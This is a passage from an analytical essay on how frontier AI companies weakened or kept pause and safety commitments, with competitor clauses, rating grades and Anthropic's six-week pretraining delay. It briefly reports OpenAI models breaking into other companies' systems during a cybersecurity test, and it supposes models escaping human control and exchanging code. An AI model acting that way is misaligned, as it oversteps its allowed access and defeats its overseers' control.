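Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any pause commitment that a company enforces on itself has this flaw. Anthropic could also have addressed it by letting an outsider decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

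OpenAI and Google DeepMind give shorter explanations. OpenAI argues that its own safeguards would reduce risk less if a rival's model had none, and Google DeepMind argues that some measures help society only if everyone adopts them. None of the frameworks mentions fear of losing customers to a faster rival, although Williams and colleagues note that safeguards can be costly and slow to build.

SaferAI's researchers found that companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. That describes xAI better than it describes Anthropic's rewrite, because xAI's reason for dropping the thresholds in its draft framework remains unclear. Anthropic gave a reason in its changelog even for the insider-threat change that Campos criticised in 2025, saying that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing it. The reasoning may be sound, but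 Anthropic published it only days before releasing the models in question.

A good explanation for dropping one promise doesn't restore trust in the next. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. GovAI was also critical at first, but came to think that openly dropping the pause commitment was better than keeping it and using the escape clause later. It also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

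### How one weak safeguard can lower the rest

Suppose four developers, A to D, have equally capable models, and D releases its model with weak filters against biological misuse. Williams and colleagues divide the decision that A now faces into three steps:

1. **Has D's model crossed a dangerous threshold?** Developers struggle to answer this even about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it knew whether the model needed them. D may also exaggerate what its model can do.
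2. **Are D's safeguards really weaker?** D may keep some of them secret, and A has an interest in believing that its own are better.
3. **Can A lower its safeguards without meaningfully raising the total risk?** A has to decide what counts as meaningful, and which safeguards it could weaken.

If developer A wrongly answers yes to all three questions, it weakens protections that were doing some good. Developer B then sees two rivals with weak safeguards instead of one and weakens its own, so developer C soon sees three. This continues until every developer has matched the standard of the least careful one.

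OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop it from falling to D's level but let it settle just above. If D or a newcomer then went lower, OpenAI could follow. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote also don't require a company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

Even correct decisions can add up to a large increase in risk. As an invented example, suppose six developers each allow themselves to raise the total risk by 10%, measured from wherever the previous developer left it. After all six have acted, the total risk is:

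1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77 times the original

If six developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each allows itself to raise the current level of risk by 10%, total risk rises by 77% without any developer breaking its own rule. If they all measured from the original level, the first would use up the whole allowance and the other five would have to keep their safeguards. But no framework sets a shared starting level.

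The argument that A's filters stop mattering once D has released its model also depends on how the harm happens. For a biological attack, it holds only if attackers know about D's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three. Accidents are simpler, because a second company that lowers its standards will expose more people to harms such as dangerous health advice, even if D has already released its model.

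The argument is weakest for loss of control. If two poorly protected models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% (1 − 0.99²). They might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

FLI's reviewers similarly warned that these conditions encourage a collective race to the bottom. So far, though, the clearest harm is that companies have weakened their promises. In July 2026 Anthropic still said that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead had "not yet arisen".

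### When a competitor condition makes sense

A competitor condition on security measures is easiest to defend when anyone can already download an equally capable model. A thief would then gain little by stealing Google DeepMind's version, so expensive protection for its weights would do little good. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice appears to permit this comparison for security, but is less clear about other safeguards. Google DeepMind's current clause comes close to the case of a downloadable model, although "publicly available" could also cover models that people can use but not download.

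The wider defence is that a careful developer does more good by staying in the race. RogerDearnaley gives an example in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, then Anthropic stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

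The conclusion follows from those numbers, but they don't include the effect of Anthropic's own progress on its rivals. If staying in the race made everyone hurry and so cut Anthropic's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 55%, stopping would be the better choice. Every developer can also believe that it is the one with the 80% chance. A competitor condition protects the public from a careless rival only if the company using it is more careful, and the company makes that judgement itself.

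Outside checks would help, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to get an outsider to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker. Anthropic now requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with rivals, and it must publish its reasoning. OpenAI must announce any change.

Companies in other industries rarely get this allowance. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator that it needed fewer safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also warn that the courts may be unsympathetic, because a company that recognised a risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

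### Did the ratings punish the retreat?

FLI's grades for frameworks rose in the first edition after each of these changes:

| Change | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind adds a competitor condition (February 2025) | D- | D+ |
| OpenAI adds a competitor condition (April 2025) | D- | C |
| Anthropic drops its general pause commitment (February 2026) | C+ | B- |

Anthropic's case is the most striking because the reviewers clearly noticed the change. The Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer as writing that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts. They also criticised three other companies for weakening pause commitments. Google DeepMind's grade fell from a C+ to a C, OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-.

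The most likely explanation is that Anthropic added more than it removed, by the reviewers' standards. A pause commitment is one provision among many in a domain with four indicators. The new policy introduced regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of them, and the reviewers praised the framework's detail and outside checks. Anthropic had also published its California framework since the previous edition, which widened the range of risks it covered.

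Averaging could have hidden a penalty too. If all seven reviewers graded the domain and one lowered Anthropic's grade by one step, the average would fall by only about 0.04 points, and a little extra credit from the others would outweigh that.

Some reviewers may have thought the old promise was worth little. GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and knew about the escape clause. A reviewer who shared that doubt would have little reason to lower Anthropic's grade for admitting that it might not pause. But FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change, which suggests that at least part of the panel valued the promise.

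FLI told Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", so the company's lower grade could be a penalty for weakening its commitments. But the reviewers also criticised the company for having no clear decision-maker and no audits. If weaker pause commitments were the main cause, Anthropic's grade should have fallen too.

FLI therefore criticized developers in its comments for weakening their pause commitments, but did not consistently lower their grades for it. A developer that cares mostly about its letter grade could conclude that it can drop a demanding promise if it publishes enough new reports. FLI could avoid this by grading pause commitments separately, or by capping the grade of any company that withdraws one.

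FLI's Max Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed to the number of companies that had answered it. But a company gives up much less by answering a survey than by keeping a promise to pause.

### The six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model, although it had not promised to do so. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, back by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment.

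The announcement followed a change in Amodei's position. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that Anthropic had always tried to create a race to the top, but that developers now also had to improve their models more slowly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the November essay as a follow-up.

The delay is the best evidence against the view that dropping the pause commitment left Anthropic free to ignore safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has stopped training too. Sam Altman said it was forced to pause after its models broke into other companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

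A voluntary delay is less useful to outsiders than a commitment, because they can't predict it and may not be able to check it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

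The six-week delay may also have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate that they would arrive two to three days later, about 6% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

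Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models during its first 14 days. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept this promise as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure isn't independent support. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise badly inadequate.

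These estimates measure how long dangerous capabilities would be delayed, but Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training the model. Six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the capabilities arrived only three days later. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how much safer the work has made the next model, so the benefit could be much larger than the forecast suggests or close to nothing.

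The ratings probably did little to cause the delay. FLI had already told Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, but a single delay doesn't restore it, and Amodei didn't cite the index when he explained the delay. Pressure from inside the company is a better explanation. By September, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate on a slower pace.
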